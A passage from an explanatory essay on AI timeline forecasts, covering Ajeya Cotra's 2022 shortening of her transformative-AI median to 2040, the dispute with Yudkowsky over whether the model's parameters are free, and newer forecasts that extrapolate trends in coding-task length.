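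Cotra shortened her timeline before most of these measurements existed. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) drew attention to her new median of 2040 in early August 2022. She had raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% in 2020 to 35%, and she gave a 15% probability by 2030. Her probability for 2050 rose only from 50% to 60%, so most of the change was in the earlier years.

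The most important reason was that she had lowered her bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. Two years later she thought automating most of the work in AI research would be enough. As a simplified example, she supposed that human researchers were ten years away from an AI system that could do science. With AI systems that made their field advance ten times as fast, they would be only one year away.

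This also led Cotra to give more weight to short horizons. She had given weight to long ones partly because a transformative model might have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does, and training it to do that could require very long practice tasks. But a system that automates AI research could do much of its work on tasks similar to those in its training, and there is a great deal of code to learn from. She also added a hypothesis in which a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain is enough. This hypothesis assumes an effective horizon of about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds in her original short-horizon hypothesis, so the training requirement is proportionally lower.

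She also corrected the starting price of computation, because she had underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how many FLOP a dollar could buy in 2020. In the years when the gap between affordable and required compute in her model shrinks by 0.42 OOM a year, one extra OOM of affordable compute brings the date forward by a little over two years. The eight-month halving time brings the date forward by about as much under the medium-horizon hypothesis with its ceiling in place.

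Most of her ten-year shift came from parts of the model other than the halving time. She did not list a shorter halving time by itself among her reasons. The closest reason was that she now expected growing investment and partly automated research to speed up both hardware and algorithms, which Davidson later modeled in detail. One reader asked whether she still assumed a halving every two and a half years, since newer work suggested one year.

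Cotra counted one algorithmic improvement, the Chinchilla result, as a reason for a later date, even though it saves compute. She had based the network's size on the brain and then estimated how much data it would need. The Chinchilla result implied that a network of that size needs more data than she had thought.

A commenter objected that developers could still follow the old recipe, so a better one could only make transformative AI arrive sooner. Another replied that the effect depends on which target the forecaster holds fixed, because the better recipe lowers the compute needed to reach a certain level of performance but raises the compute needed to train a brain-sized network with the best balance of compute and data. The first commenter doubted that anyone should assume the second target, with good reason, since under that assumption a discovery that saves compute can push the forecast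 date later.

### The objection that the parameters are free

The debate about Cotra's report resumed after Alexander's essay. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalled that when the report came out, he set each parameter in her spreadsheet to the value he thought most accurate and got a median of about 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had criticised the report from the start, took this as evidence against the method. If the same model could give 2030 or 2050, he asked, "why not admit that the intuition comes first"?

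Kokotajlo replied that he didn't think the intuition had come first in his case, because working with the model had changed his expectations. He agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. He used the model to express, refine and sometimes correct his intuitions, but they still played a central part. He had long considered Cotra's framework the best starting point for discussing timelines. He mainly disagreed with the training requirement, which he thought should be much lower. He also suspected that it would fall faster than she projected.

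In the simplified medium-horizon case, different assumptions can produce the same arrival date. With physical compute growing 2.8-fold a year from 2020, transformative AI arrives in 2030 if the compute requirement halves every five and a half months, with no ceiling on the total reduction. It also arrives in 2030 if the requirement halves only every two years but starts at 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP instead of 3 × 10³⁴. Arrival in 2030 would therefore not be enough to show which of these assumptions was right.

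Yudkowsky's objection applies more strongly to the training requirement than to the rate of algorithmic progress, because a forecaster who wants a particular date has far more room to get it by adjusting the requirement. Cotra's distributions for the requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, and no experiment could narrow them directly. Researchers can measure algorithmic progress, though with difficulty, and most estimates fall between 1.5-fold and tenfold a year.

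Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had defended a more modest use of the report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He treated it as a tool for informing views about timelines, which is how it was presented, rather than a complete method for producing them. On that reading, it is not a flaw that people with different views get different dates from it. But Cotra wrote in 2022 that the model's results had been close to her overall view in 2020 because other considerations had done little to change them, so for her, at least, the model's median had served as a forecast.

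Another commenter suspected that social pressure had influenced the result. In this view, if Cotra had used a faster algorithmic rate, she might have changed other parameters until the date looked reasonable again. The commenter cited as evidence her 2022 revision, which shortened her timelines in several ways without directly changing the algorithmic rate. Other inputs to the model could therefore also have produced an earlier date.

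Alexander answered that Cotra had little choice about the algorithmic rate, because Hernandez and Brown's was the only suitable study. He added that her forecast would have been far too late even if she had adjusted their result upwards instead of downwards. But that adjustment could have largely corrected the rate itself. Cotra lengthened their 16-month halving time by a factor of 1.8, and shortening it by the same factor would have given about nine months, close to the later estimates. The forecast would still have been late, mainly because of the ceilings, for which she had almost no evidence.

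The commenter's suspicion is therefore possible but unproved. Cotra acknowledged in 2022 that she faced pressures in both directions. Large revisions might make her earlier work look unreasonable, but most of the people around her expected AI to arrive soon and criticised her only for being too slow. Neither pressure shows that she chose a parameter to get a particular result.

Newer forecasts narrow the choice by using evidence from existing models instead of the brain, as Crox did. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, extrapolates METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and uses the result to set the effective compute needed for an AI system that can replace a company's programmers. It also reports that Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data, and that GATE, a similar model from Epoch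 AI, gives 2034.

An error in the algorithmic rate matters less in a forecast that extrapolates the trend in task length. Suppose that, on the current trend, models will reach the required task length in five years. A forecaster who thinks effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year will put the requirement 5 OOM away, while one who thinks it grows by 0.6 OOM a year will put it 3 OOM away. Both get five years, because each uses the same rate to calculate the size of the gap and how fast it closes. The two rates give different dates only if growth departs from the trend, for instance because spending on compute slows or AI systems speed up research.

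The authors still have to guess which task length is long enough and whether the trend will stay exponential or steepen. With their central settings, an earlier version of the model gave 2027 or 2028 for a similar milestone, while the new one gives 2032. They attribute most of the delay to a change in how they model AI speeding up AI research, and say this change moved their views more than new data did.
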